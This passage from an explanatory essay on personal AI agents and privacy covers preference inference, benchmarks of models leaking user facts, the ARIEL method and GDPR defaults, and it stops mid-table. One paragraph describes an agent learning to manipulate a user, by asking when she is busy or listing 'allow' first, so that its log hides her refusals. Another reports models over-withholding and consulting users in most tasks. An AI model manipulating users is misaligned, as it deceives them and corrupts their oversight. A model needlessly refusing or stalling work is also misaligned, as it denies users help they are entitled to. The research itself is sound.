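Two of the experiments show how such evidence can mislead. In the first, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so it would have been intact whether or not she cared about it. The algorithm gave the vase almost no weight, and the robot broke it. An agent could make the same mistake with medication that a user has never mentioned to her landlord because he never had reason to ask. In the second, Alice had used a battery to keep a toy train running. The algorithm correctly inferred that she wanted the train to run, but it also wrongly inferred that she didn't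 want batteries, because a wish to get rid of them would have left nearly the same evidence. Similarly, a user who gives up her salary details to get a flat leaves much the same evidence as one who is happy to share them.

### Three taps on "allow"

Suppose a seller's agent asks three times whether it may give her address to a buyer, and she taps "allow" each time. Before the first tap, the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the address being sensitive, meaning she would mind the agent sharing it. If she reads each request, she allows it with probability 0.2 when the address is sensitive and 0.95 when it isn't. If she taps without reading, she allows it with probability 0.95 either way.

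The attentive seller would approve all three times with probability 0.2³ = 0.008 if the address is sensitive and 0.95³ ≈ 0.857 if it isn't. Because the prior is even, the probability that the address is sensitive given three approvals is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.857), or about 1 per cent. For the other seller, both probabilities are 0.857, so the approvals leave the probability that the address is sensitive at 50 per cent.

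| Taps on "allow" | Probability of "sensitive" if she reads | Probability of "sensitive" if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 50% |
| 2 | 4% | 50% |
| 3 | 1% | 50% |

The same log supports opposite policies. On the first assumption, the agent should send the address to the next buyer without asking the seller. On the second, it has learned nothing from her and has no more reason to send the address than it had at the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a 2026 work on assistance games, explains that what a robot learns from a person's action depends on her whole policy, including what she would have done otherwise. The seller's approvals therefore show consent only if she would have refused something she minded.

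An agent could account for not knowing whether the seller reads the prompts. If it starts with even odds that she does, three taps lower the probability that the address is sensitive to about 34 per cent. A thousand more would still leave it at about a third, because a seller who never reads the prompts would also approve every time.

Lowering β doesn't describe the careless seller either. At β = 0 she would press each button half the time, but she presses "allow" 95 per cent of the time, perhaps because that dismisses the box. Errors in the model scatter across both buttons, whereas hers all go toward "allow". A designer could add a reward for dismissing the box, but then her taps would mostly show how much she dislikes boxes.

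More evidence might help. The agent could time her taps, or include a request that any attentive person would refuse, such as permission to post her bank password. If she allowed that too, she probably wasn't reading. But this conclusion assumes something about what attentive people refuse, which the agent can't learn from her taps.

### Behaviour that fits any preference

This difficulty applies to any attempt to infer preferences from behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's skill, biases and carelessness. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

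The paper first shows that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour if one can freely choose the planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. This is because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Collecting more data can't help, since the result holds even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

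Scientists often have too many hypotheses that fit, and they usually deal with this by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. On this measure, some absurd explanations do very well. Applied to the seller, they would be:

- She wants nothing, and simply does what she does.
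- In every situation she wants to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds.
- In every situation she wants to avoid doing what she does, and she always fails.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behaviour, which any explanation has to produce anyway. A more sensible explanation is that she wants to keep her address from strangers but is careless about which buttons she presses. The opposite explanation is that she wants strangers to have her address but is systematically bad at sharing it. This is almost exactly as simple, because it only adds a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner.

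Sensible explanations are probably longer than the absurd ones because they must also record how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation of one person's shopping would have to include how strong this effect was for her, and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. They give arguments for this conjecture but no proof. The length of an explanation written as a program also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, as ordinary languages can.

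Despite this result, people guess what others want all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

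### Assumptions that would fill the gap

The noisily rational model is such an assumption, because it rules out the seller who reliably gets the opposite of what she wants. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the model tolerates many errors in the description of how people choose, while the assumption of perfect choice tolerates none. But the model is still fragile. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in that description can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Nothing in the result reveals this, because a wrong model still yields a well-defined reward function, though not necessarily the person's own, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes.

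A designer could instead list known biases, such as the pull of an immediate discount, and correct for them, but this works only for the biases on the list. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) favors assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which is called resource rationality. This assumption allows for mistakes and gives more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. A rule that the seller spent ten minutes writing would then count for more than three taps she made while cooking. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. The assumption still looks like a reasonable start for a personal agent, because the agent can often measure how long its user took to decide.

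Economists who estimate preferences from choices sometimes assume a fixed reference point. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an observer can identify the reward function exactly if some known way of behaving has zero expected reward in every situation. For an agent, that might mean assuming that silence neither helps nor harms the user. This assumption would be false whenever a buyer gives up waiting for an answer. Even if it were true, the agent would still need the right model of how the user chooses.

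One could look at how a person decides as well as what she does. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player calls a bet. She may want to win, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same call either way, but if she were a computer program, someone could read her code to see which explanation was right. A user can give her agent similar information by explaining herself. When she says "I only tapped that to get rid of it," the agent learns that she wasn't reading the prompt, if it can trust her memory.

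Someone has to choose among these assumptions, and for a commercial agent it will usually be the provider. A provider that counts quick taps as consent is deciding part of what its users are presumed to want, even if it describes the result as learned from them.

### Assistance games since 2025

Until recently, researchers had tested assistance games only on toy problems with fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses they had in mind. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks,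 it removed the rest.

In an earlier attempt, an assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm learned to build little or nothing, because most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost it points. An agent that loses points for every unwelcome disclosure, and can't work out which are welcome, might similarly learn to withhold everything.

Laidlaw and colleagues also had to predict what human players would do. Even though the game had a definite goal, models that assumed players choose nearly optimally predicted their actions poorly. Models that imitated recordings of five real players did much better, and combining imitation with planning produced the best assistants. A personal agent has less room to learn by trial and error, because Robb can't take his address back from a buyer the way a player can break a misplaced block.

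Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a version of the game for language models. The moves are messages, one model plays the user, and another judges whether the assistant achieved the user's aim. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds a game of this kind, with the user's aims written in ordinary language. To make the game more realistic, the assistant's model of the user differs from the simulated user it deals with.

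Other recent work infers unstated preferences from the record of what an agent has done for its user. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) gives the example of a user who books a cheap restaurant, visits a free attraction and rents a compact car. These bookings go through different tools with no settings in common, but together they suggest that the user favours affordable options. The paper's method, PREFINE, writes each guess as a sentence and keeps it only after checking it against the user's past behaviour. A user could read and correct a sentence like "gives her address only after payment", but she might dislike finding one that says she is short of money.

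### Preferences that form when someone asks

In an assistance game, the human's preferences, θ, are fixed, and the human knows them from the start. But many people have no settled view about whether a landlord may know their salary until someone asks, and the way of asking may affect the answer, as the order of the gift cards may have done at the mall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons as they need them. Sometimes those values don't settle the matter, and a person neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally good. An agent that reports an 80 per cent probability that such a user minds would be estimating a preference the user hasn't formed yet.

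Arguably, people form new preferences from concerns they already have. A woman who has never considered what her landlord should know about her may still consistently care about not appearing poor, and an agent that understood this could predict what she would decide. This argument is strongest in routine cases. When she is undecided, asking her is useful because it gives her the chance to decide.

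An agent that can influence a user's preferences has an incentive to shift them in a convenient direction. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that maximises its estimate of a person's reward may do better by changing her behaviour than by serving her as she is. If refusals get in the way of an agent's tasks, it could learn to ask when the user is busy, or to list "allow" first. Its log would then make it look as if the user rarely minds anything.

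Preferences also change as people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling people's mistakes assumed a fixed pattern of behaviour. Robb understood "Allow Always" much better after the failed sale, so his later choices should count for more.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly to the view that an AI system serves someone well by satisfying her preferences as fully as possible. They propose that an assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. A good assistant doesn't pretend to be certain what its user wants, doesn't apply a preference from one context to another without good reason, and respects other people's preferences and values as well as hers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social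 Norms* (2026) takes up this criticism and adds that current training methods rely on a snapshot of preferences, while users and the world keep changing.

Judging an agent by what a good human assistant would do has clear attractions when information is sensitive. An agent that maximised its user's satisfaction would pass on her friend's diagnosis if that made an errand easier and the user didn't mind. A good human assistant wouldn't, and we can know that without studying the user's past conduct.

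But inference is still necessary under these standards. A good assistant also knows, for example, whether their employer minds calls at home. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant has to learn each user's preferences, and treat this as a separate task from learning how to help given those preferences. Their proposal therefore does more to limit what an agent may do with an inferred preference than to replace the inference. It also shifts some of the disagreement to the question of what a good assistant would do.

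### Deriving a secret in order to protect it

An agent sometimes has to infer a sensitive fact before it can know there is something to protect. In the grocery invoice example, an agent that never connects gluten-free bread with coeliac disease will see nothing wrong with sending the invoice to the user's employer. It can withhold the invoice for the right reason only if it first infers the illness, so protecting her better in this way means inferring more about her that she never told it.

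Inferring unstated preferences takes the same skill that developers want for personalisation. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives instructions for writing test conversations in which a perceptive reader can infer a user's background though it is never stated. In the model example, a user asks for snack ideas and mentions that a doctor has put her mother on metformin, a diabetes drug. The reader should conclude that diabetes runs on the mother's side of the family. An agent that draws this conclusion could suggest better snacks and keep the family history out of a message to an insurer. Either way, it has inferred a medical fact about the mother, who may never have used the agent.

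An agent can avoid some of these inferences by sending as little as possible. If the employer wants proof of address, the agent can pick a document that shows little besides the address, even if it doesn't know what the grocery invoice would reveal. But this doesn't cover every case. In the example of the pregnant woman's dinner and travel plans, each message already contained little more than the errand required, and only someone who put the two together would have noticed the problem.

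The agent could also derive the fact, use it to choose a message and then discard it. That would address the complaint about what agents keep, though the user would have to trust that the agent had deleted it. Storing the conclusion is riskier. A rule such as "don't let her employer find out about the coeliac disease" is shorter and clearer than the invoices behind it, and a file of such rules would list exactly what she hides and from whom. Given what Shane Mac's bot posted in Slack, an agent might plausibly expose that file.

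The most convincing reply is that the secret wouldn't be safe even if the agent didn't know it, since the employer's software could still infer it from the invoice. But this only justifies inferring what a recipient could learn by combining a message the agent is about to send with information the recipient already has. It doesn't justify searching ten years of mail for secrets in case one of them comes up. Even an agent that keeps to this limit can reveal something by what it leaves out. If it answers every question about a colleague's dinner except the one about wine, the colleague may guess why.

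## How well language models judge sensitivity

A model that has correctly inferred a user's secrets must still judge whether she would mind a particular message. It can judge by the privacy norm, which is what most people would mind, or by her own privacy preference. Suppose that 80 per cent of tenants would object if their agents told a landlord that they had changed jobs. A model that relied on perfect knowledge of the norm would withhold the news from every landlord and be right about four tenants in five. Learning more about what people in general think would not help it with the remaining tenants, such as one who wants her landlord to hear about her promotion.

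Most tests measure how well models' judgments of sensitivity match the norm. A benchmark, a fixed set of test cases, usually gives each case one right answer, so it can't account for users who want different things.

### Rating how private a text is

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) had 13 language models and 677 people from 45 countries rate how private 250 texts were, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The texts came from ten sources, including Enron emails, medical questions, Reddit confessions and Yelp reviews. Each model rated every text five times, while each person rated 20 texts, which gave each text about 55 human ratings.

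The people disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement one would expect by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if everyone gives the same ratings and 0 if they agree no better than chance. For all 677 people it was 0.39, so their disagreement was 61 per cent of what chance would produce. When Meisenbacher and colleagues compared people two at a time, the average was 0.54.

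Most models, especially the larger ones, came very close to the average human rating of each text. They matched individual people much less well, about as well as one person matched another. Part of this difference arises because averaging 55 ratings smooths out each rater's quirks. One person's ratings would probably also fit the average better than they fit another person's. Still, a user who relied on one of these models to judge what she finds private would do about as well relying on a stranger.

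The models also agreed with each other more than people did. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.84 among the seven commercial models and 0.98 among OpenAI's three. Agents that run on the same model would probably make the same misjudgements, whereas human assistants would make different ones.

On average the models rated texts as slightly more private than people did (2.6 against 2.4), largely because of the small models. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B averaged 3.6, while GPT-4.1 (2.2) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2.1) averaged below people. GPT-4.1 made errors in both directions that partly cancel out in its average. It rated posts from a mental health forum as more private than people did (3.5 against 3.2) and tweets as less private (1.0 against 1.6).

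When people explained their ratings, some said they looked for names, some went by the topic, and some imagined how embarrassed the writer would be. One person always chose "harmless" if the text didn't identify anyone. The models nearly always cited how sensitive the content was and how identifiable the writer was, the two criteria in their instructions. None of the instructions named a recipient, and under contextual integrity nobody can judge whether a flow of information is appropriate without knowing who receives it.

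### Facts in an assistant's memory

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested models on writing messages to many recipients. They used a model to invent ten people, with an average of 147 facts each about matters such as money, health and legal trouble. Each person had about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. For each task, the model under test saw all of the person's facts and wrote one message to one recipient.

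Mireshghallah and colleagues had about 67,000 pairs of a fact and a task, far too many for human judges, so they used GPT-5 to label which facts each task required and which would be inappropriate to share. GPT-5 answered ten times in each of three roles, based on Westin's fundamentalist, pragmatist and unconcerned consumers, and a label counted only if all three roles agreed. On average, a task had 7 facts to share, 84 to withhold and about 56 excluded from the test. Westin's groups predict individual behavior poorly, but here they were used only to filter out debatable cases. The remaining labels are still GPT-5's predictions of what people would agree on.

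Each model attempted every task five times, and a fact counted as leaked if the model revealed it even once in a task where it should have withheld it. The table also shows how many of the necessary facts the models shared on average, because a model could avoid every leak by writing nothing.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
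| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-5 had leaked 0.1 per cent of the facts after one task, 9.6 per cent after 40 tasks, and 25.1 per cent after attempting all 40 tasks five times. If each of the five rounds had leaked an independent random 9.6 per cent, the total would have been about 40 per cent, so GPT-5 did leak some facts repeatedly. But most of the facts it leaked overall had not leaked in the first round. A user who tested her agent once and found no leaks would therefore have learned little about what it would leak next time.

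Models were fairly good at choosing the relevant subject but worse at choosing which details of it to share. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82 per cent of the financial facts it needed and 14 per cent of those it didn't need. In other examples, from GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B, a model gave a human resources office the case number of an employee's divorce and told a landlord that a nurse had lost her licence to practise. When an emergency room asked about symptoms, a model mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500.

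Stricter instructions to be careful made GPT-5 leak less, but it also shared fewer of the necessary facts, apparently because it wrote less. Letting a version of Qwen-3 reason before it answered worked better, reducing leaks with almost no loss in task performance.

The benchmark may be too lenient because it counted a leak only if the message stated the whole fact, so it missed hints. It may also be too harsh because it used a prompt, copied from OpenAI's own memory feature, with the instruction that the memories "should be considered" in composing the message. This encouraged models to use more than the task required.

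Training can improve or worsen a model's judgement. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same benchmark and reports that further training for helpfulness can make a model worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones. In its example, such a model mentions an inheritance dispute in a visa application. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan and colleagues (2025) used only about 700 synthetic examples to train models to reason about whether a flow of information was appropriate. The models disclosed substantially less inappropriate information and did their tasks as well as before. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, the collection of norm violations that Guo and colleagues used in their study of privacy boundaries.

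### Requests with missing context

Sometimes a request doesn't contain enough information for anyone to judge it. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insurance agent who wants to send a client's insurance information to a coworker on Slack. The coworker may be looking after the client while the insurance agent is on leave, or may just want to gossip. The test's answer was that sharing would be inappropriate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro approved it, assuming that direct messages between colleagues are secure and that the company follows standard procedures.

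Yi and colleagues took 493 scenarios from PrivacyLens and 270 from a similar collection, ConfAIde. Sharing was inappropriate in all of them, so they added a counterpart to each in which sharing was appropriate. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether it was okay to share the information, and scored the answers on precision and recall. Precision is the proportion of a model's approvals that were right, so it falls when the model over-discloses. Recall is the proportion of appropriate disclosures that the model approved, so it falls when the model over-withholds.

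On the PrivacyLens scenarios, precision was between 86 and 92 per cent and recall between 63 and 76 per cent, so these models erred mainly by withholding. Small changes to the question had large effects. When Yi and colleagues asked Gemini to consider privacy norms, its recall fell from 69 to 41 per cent, while precision rose by only five points. On the ConfAIde scenarios, they told Claude to share as much as possible while respecting privacy, and its recall fell from 75 to 54 per cent. The mention of privacy seems to have outweighed the instruction to share.

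Yi and colleagues put each scenario to Gemini 100 times to find out whether the scenarios themselves were ambiguous. Its answers varied more when sharing was appropriate than when it wasn't. The six researchers then labelled a sample, and they also disagreed more about cases where sharing was appropriate. Some apparently excessive caution may therefore be a reasonable response to missing facts.

The researchers next added details to the scenarios. Neutral details, such as the data subject's achievements in environmental science, helped very little. Details that confirmed or corrected the models' assumptions, such as whether the recipient was authorised, helped most, raising precision by up to 13.3 per cent and recall by up to 22.3 per cent. On the PrivacyLens scenarios, the most useful detail for all three models was whether the data subject had consented.

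An agent would probably gain less in practice, because the model that wrote the details had the right answer and made each detail point towards it. A real user's reply might be vague or settle nothing. The result about consent is still useful, because an agent can't work out by reasoning alone whether the client agreed and has to find a record or ask someone.

Models that withheld too much in this test belong to the same families as models that leaked freely in CIMemories, probably because the tasks differ. Yi and colleagues asked about one information flow at a time, so the model had to consider whether that flow was appropriate. In CIMemories, the model wrote a letter with 147 facts available, and nothing made it consider whether to share each one. A personal agent's work is much more like writing the letter, so its answers to direct questions about privacy are a poor guide to what it will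 send.

### Agents at work in a mailbox

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a test that is closer to a personal agent's actual work. Its benchmark, PrivacyBench, contains 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences. In each sequence, an agent handles four to eight tasks for one user, with access to mail, a calendar, notes and a tool for posting on social media. New messages arrive between tasks, and the agent has to search for what it needs among unrelated items. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it. In one sequence, Cynthia, who is looking after some rare plants, should receive the door code and the care guide, but none of the private information mentioned nearby.

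Staab and colleagues first tested six models without special instructions about privacy. The agents completed most of their tasks, but leaked information in 10 to 32 per cent of all tasks. The best agent, which ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, avoided leaks in 89.5 per cent of individual tasks, but in only 52.9 per cent of task sequences. This is close to the roughly 51 per cent expected for a typical sequence of six tasks if errors are independent.

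Between 86 and 92 per cent of the leaks occurred in tasks that the agent completed successfully, so a user who checks only whether the task got done would miss most leaks. A short instruction to preserve the user's privacy barely helped, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash it made leaks slightly more common.

PrivacyFlow, their proposed remedy, makes the agent plan before it acts:

1. It rates how sensitive the requested information is and looks for crossings between contexts, such as a family matter going into a public post.
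2. It drafts a plan that records where each piece of information came from, whom it concerns and what each recipient already knows.
3. It simulates what each recipient could work out by combining the new information with the old.
4. It checks every flow, including those inferences, against the norms of the context.
5. It carries out the plan, revises it to share less, blocks it or consults the user.

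The third step amounts to deriving a secret in order to protect it, limited to what a particular recipient could infer.

| Model | Sequences without a leak, ordinary agent | With PrivacyFlow | Average task score, ordinary agent | With PrivacyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 0.92 | 0.77 |
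| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% | 69.8% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The same models improved greatly, so they were evidently capable of better judgement than they had shown. But they also finished less of their work. GPT-5.4's average task score fell from 0.92 to 0.77, and it tried to consult the user in 89 per cent of tasks.

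Staab and colleagues examined 200 of the leaks that remained with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In half of them, the agent sent more detail than the task required, such as an exact street address to someone who only needed to confirm a ZIP code. In another 31 per cent, it misjudged how sensitive something was or who had permission to see it. For example, when a customs broker made a broad request for technical specifications, the agent sent a secret formula. Less often, it sent something harmless in general but revealing to that recipient, such as the words "medical hardship" to a hospital that could look up the patient's records.

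These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary mail, because the test scenarios were built to put sensitive facts next to the ones a task required. Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and scored the results, which may have favoured the Gemini agents. Stronger models than these six were available by December 2026 and may leak less. However, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash in this test, so greater general ability doesn't guarantee better judgement about what to share.

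### Predicting one person's decisions

PrivacyBench and CIMemories compare an agent's behavior with model-generated norms. A user would instead judge the agent by whether it does what she would have done.

Software that learns one person's privacy decisions is older than language models. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes early assistants for phone permissions that grouped people with similar preferences into profiles, then used a person's profile to decide which permissions an app should get. Bin Liu and colleagues published such work in 2016. Later systems, including one by Primal Wijesekera and colleagues in 2017, made predictions from the circumstances of a request, such as which app was asking and for what. These systems needed many users to share their decisions with a central party, and they didn't transfer easily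 to new subjects. For example, an assistant that had learned when someone lets a map use her location couldn't use that to predict what she would tell her landlord.

A language model's training has already covered a lot about landlords, so the model may need only a few examples of what a particular user wants. One approach is to imitate the user's whole way of thinking. *PrivacyReasoner* (2026) generates comments a given person might make about a privacy controversy and reports that they capture concerns a simpler method misses. One of its own examples is less convincing. The real user, discussing a US scheme to label the security of connected devices, joked about whether to worry more about a camera or a water heater "leaking its temperature", but both methods produced earnest comments praising a commissioner's efforts.

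Flemings and colleagues tried to predict something narrower, namely whether a user would allow or refuse a particular flow.

### How ARIEL decides

ARIEL combines a language model with fixed rules of logic. It keeps a record of flows that the user has already allowed or refused, each described by its five elements. When a new request arrives, ARIEL looks for an earlier decision that settles it.

Before any request comes in, the language model ranks the possible values of each element except the data subject, who is always the user. It ranks data types from least to most sensitive, recipients from most to least trusted, senders from most to least authority, and terms of transfer from the strongest safeguards and clearest purpose to the weakest. The model bases these rankings on the user's record where it can. If a user let her parents see something but refused the same request from friends,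 the model ranks parents as more trusted. Where the record contains nothing relevant, the model uses its knowledge of norms. For one user, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted data into six levels, from public information at level 1 to health data at level 6.

For each new request, ARIEL then does the following:

1. It finds the earlier decisions that match the request in every element or differ in only one.
2. It has the language model place both values of the differing element on the ranking.
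3. It applies two rules. If the user refused the earlier flow and the new one is at the same level or a riskier one, that counts as a vote to refuse. If she allowed the earlier flow and the new one is at the same level or a safer one, that counts as a vote to allow.
4. It follows the majority. If the votes are tied, or no earlier decision settles the matter, it escalates to the user.

Flemings and colleagues illustrate the rules with a Social Security number, which Americans use to identify themselves to banks and government offices. A user who gave a bank her full number to open an account would presumably also give it part of the number for the same purpose. A user who refused a hospital part of her number when making an appointment would presumably refuse it the full number. The reverse inferences don't hold:

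| Earlier decision | New request, otherwise identical | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed the full number | Part of the number | Allow |
| Refused part of the number | The full number | Refuse |
| Allowed part of the number | The full number | Ask the user |
| Refused the full number | Part of the number | Ask the user |

ARIEL extends an approval only to requests that are no riskier than the one the user approved. This is stricter than the usual way of learning from examples, in which one approval makes similar approvals seem more likely. The user can also trace each verdict to the decision behind it.

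The logic still depends on how finely the model ranks the values, because both rules treat two values at the same level as equivalent. One of the six levels in the example is "sensitive personal and location information", which could easily include both the full Social Security number and part of it. If it did, permission to share part of the number would count as permission to share all of it, and the result in the third row of the table would wrongly be "Allow".

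### How much the logic adds

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on answers from two existing surveys. The smart-home survey asked people whether a voice assistant's provider could share their information with various recipients, and the education survey asked about flows of student data. For each person, ARIEL received 60 answers as past decisions and predicted 10 others, which served as new requests. This gave 5,000 new requests from 500 people in the smart-home survey and 3,020 from 302 people in the education survey.

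The table shows GPT-5's F1 scores, out of 100, for predicting which flows people would allow. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure that is high only if both are high.

| What GPT-5 had to work with | Smart home: F1 | Requests judged | Education: F1 | Requests judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge of norms | 27.1 | 5,000 | 62.9 | 3,020 |
| A written list of norms from the survey | 58.4 | 5,000 | 51.2 | 3,020 |
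| The user's past decisions in the prompt | 79.0 | 5,000 | 74.0 | 3,020 |
| The same, with the option to abstain | 80.0 | 4,921 | 74.4 | 2,961 |
| ARIEL | 87.4 | 3,810 | 84.8 | 1,603 |

Written norms were not enough for GPT-5 to predict people's decisions well. In the smart-home survey, people allowed 1,765 of the 5,000 flows, so a program that approved every request would have had an F1 of 52 for predicting approvals, almost twice GPT-5's score on its own. GPT-5 did much better at predicting refusals, with an F1 of 78.3, which suggests that it refused many flows that people would have allowed. The written norms improved its predictions for the smart-home requests but worsened them for the education ones. Giving it sixty of the user's own decisions helped much more than either set of norms.

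Most of ARIEL's lead over plain prompting came from setting aside hard cases. In the smart-home data, ARIEL left 1,190 requests to the user. When Flemings and colleagues scored plain prompting on only the 3,810 requests that ARIEL had judged, plain prompting reached 85.7. So 6.7 points of ARIEL's 8.4-point lead came from setting aside the hard cases, and 1.7 came from judging the others better. In the education survey, setting cases aside accounted for 8.0 of the 10.8 points.

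Setting aside the hard cases is still useful. Plain prompting scored only 60.4 on the smart-home requests that ARIEL passed to the user, so those were harder to predict. GPT-5 was bad at recognising them itself, and abstained on just 79 of the 5,000 requests when given the option. A fairer comparison would be with a model made to pass its 1,190 least certain answers to the user, but the experiment did not include one. The value of this caution also depends on how much each question burdens the user, since ARIEL would have asked about 24 per cent of the smart-home requests and 47 per cent of the education ones.

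The surveys suited ARIEL's method because they varied a few elements over fixed lists of values, so many of the cases each person judged differed in exactly one element. In real errands, a user's message to a letting agency and her next one to a dentist may differ in recipient, data type and terms, and then neither rule applies. Her agent would have to escalate more often, or loosen the rules and make them less reliable.

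The past decisions were also better evidence than most agents would have, because participants had said directly whether a flow was acceptable, whereas a log of sent mail shows only what someone disclosed. Neither survey described an AI agent acting for the user, and people may judge the same message differently when an agent sends it.

### Where the predictions go wrong

Flemings and colleagues examined 20 errors Gemini 2.5 Pro made when it had to predict from past decisions in the prompt and explain its reasoning. In 14, the model treated two different things as equivalent. One user had let close friends and parents see her contacts, and the model concluded that housemates could see them too. In another five, it found no close precedent and refused when it should have abstained. Asking for the reasoning also made this method less accurate, because the model made false claims about what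 the user wanted and then relied on them.

Of 20 ARIEL errors examined, ten came from a faulty ranking, often because a recipient such as "housemate" appeared only once or twice in the record. In five, the model put a value at the wrong level. The samples are small, but both methods seem to have trouble estimating how much a person trusts someone she has rarely mentioned.

In ARIEL's other five errors, the users had contradicted themselves. One person refused to let a voice assistant share bank details with finance apps for making transactions, then allowed the same flow with no stated purpose. ARIEL's logic was sound, since removing the purpose should make a flow less acceptable, but its answer was wrong. The person may have been tired, as each participant answered around 180 questions, or may have changed their mind or read the second question differently. An agent can't determine the reason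 from the two answers alone, and it can't easily distinguish a contradiction from a mistake in its own ranking. Flemings and colleagues suggest detecting such conflicts and asking the user, but they regard the problem as open.

A single ranking of data types also can't represent preferences that are consistent but depend on the recipient. A woman might mind her parents knowing her income more than her Social Security number, and feel the opposite about a friend. ARIEL also can't detect when someone's preferences change, so a refusal from three years ago counts as much as one from last week.

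ARIEL has no solution for new users. Without past decisions to reason from, it would escalate every request, and falling back on general norms would bring back the poor scores at the top of the table. Flemings and colleagues suggest finding a small set of questions to ask at the start, but they have not tested one. When they cut the record from 60 decisions to 20, ARIEL's F1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by only 3.4 points, but ARIEL could settle far fewer requests. A new user would therefore have to answer many more questions when she has the least reason to trust the agent.

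## Defaults and who sets them

Every personal agent has defaults, and its designer can only choose which ones. A new user's agent has no record of her decisions, and she may not have given it any rules, but a courier who needs her address will still ask for it. If the agent sends the address, its default is to share, and if it stays silent, its default is to withhold. Asking her first is also a default, but it requires a second one, because she may be asleep and the agent has to handle the courier's request in the meantime.

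Legislatures set some of these defaults and providers set many more. A model also picks up others in training, which nobody wrote down.

### Two lists of sensitive data

The best-known list of sensitive data is in Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identify a person, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. The article prohibits organisations from processing such data, including storing or reading them, unless one of ten exceptions applies. The most important exception for a personal agent is explicit consent from the person the data are about.

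This prohibition applies mostly to the provider. The GDPR exempts what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes, so Article 9 doesn't apply when a woman emails her sister about a diagnosis. The exemption doesn't cover a company that supplies the software for such activities.

California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has its own list of "sensitive personal information". It overlaps with the European one but differs in ways that matter for an agent with access to an inbox:

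| Data | GDPR, Article 9 | California |
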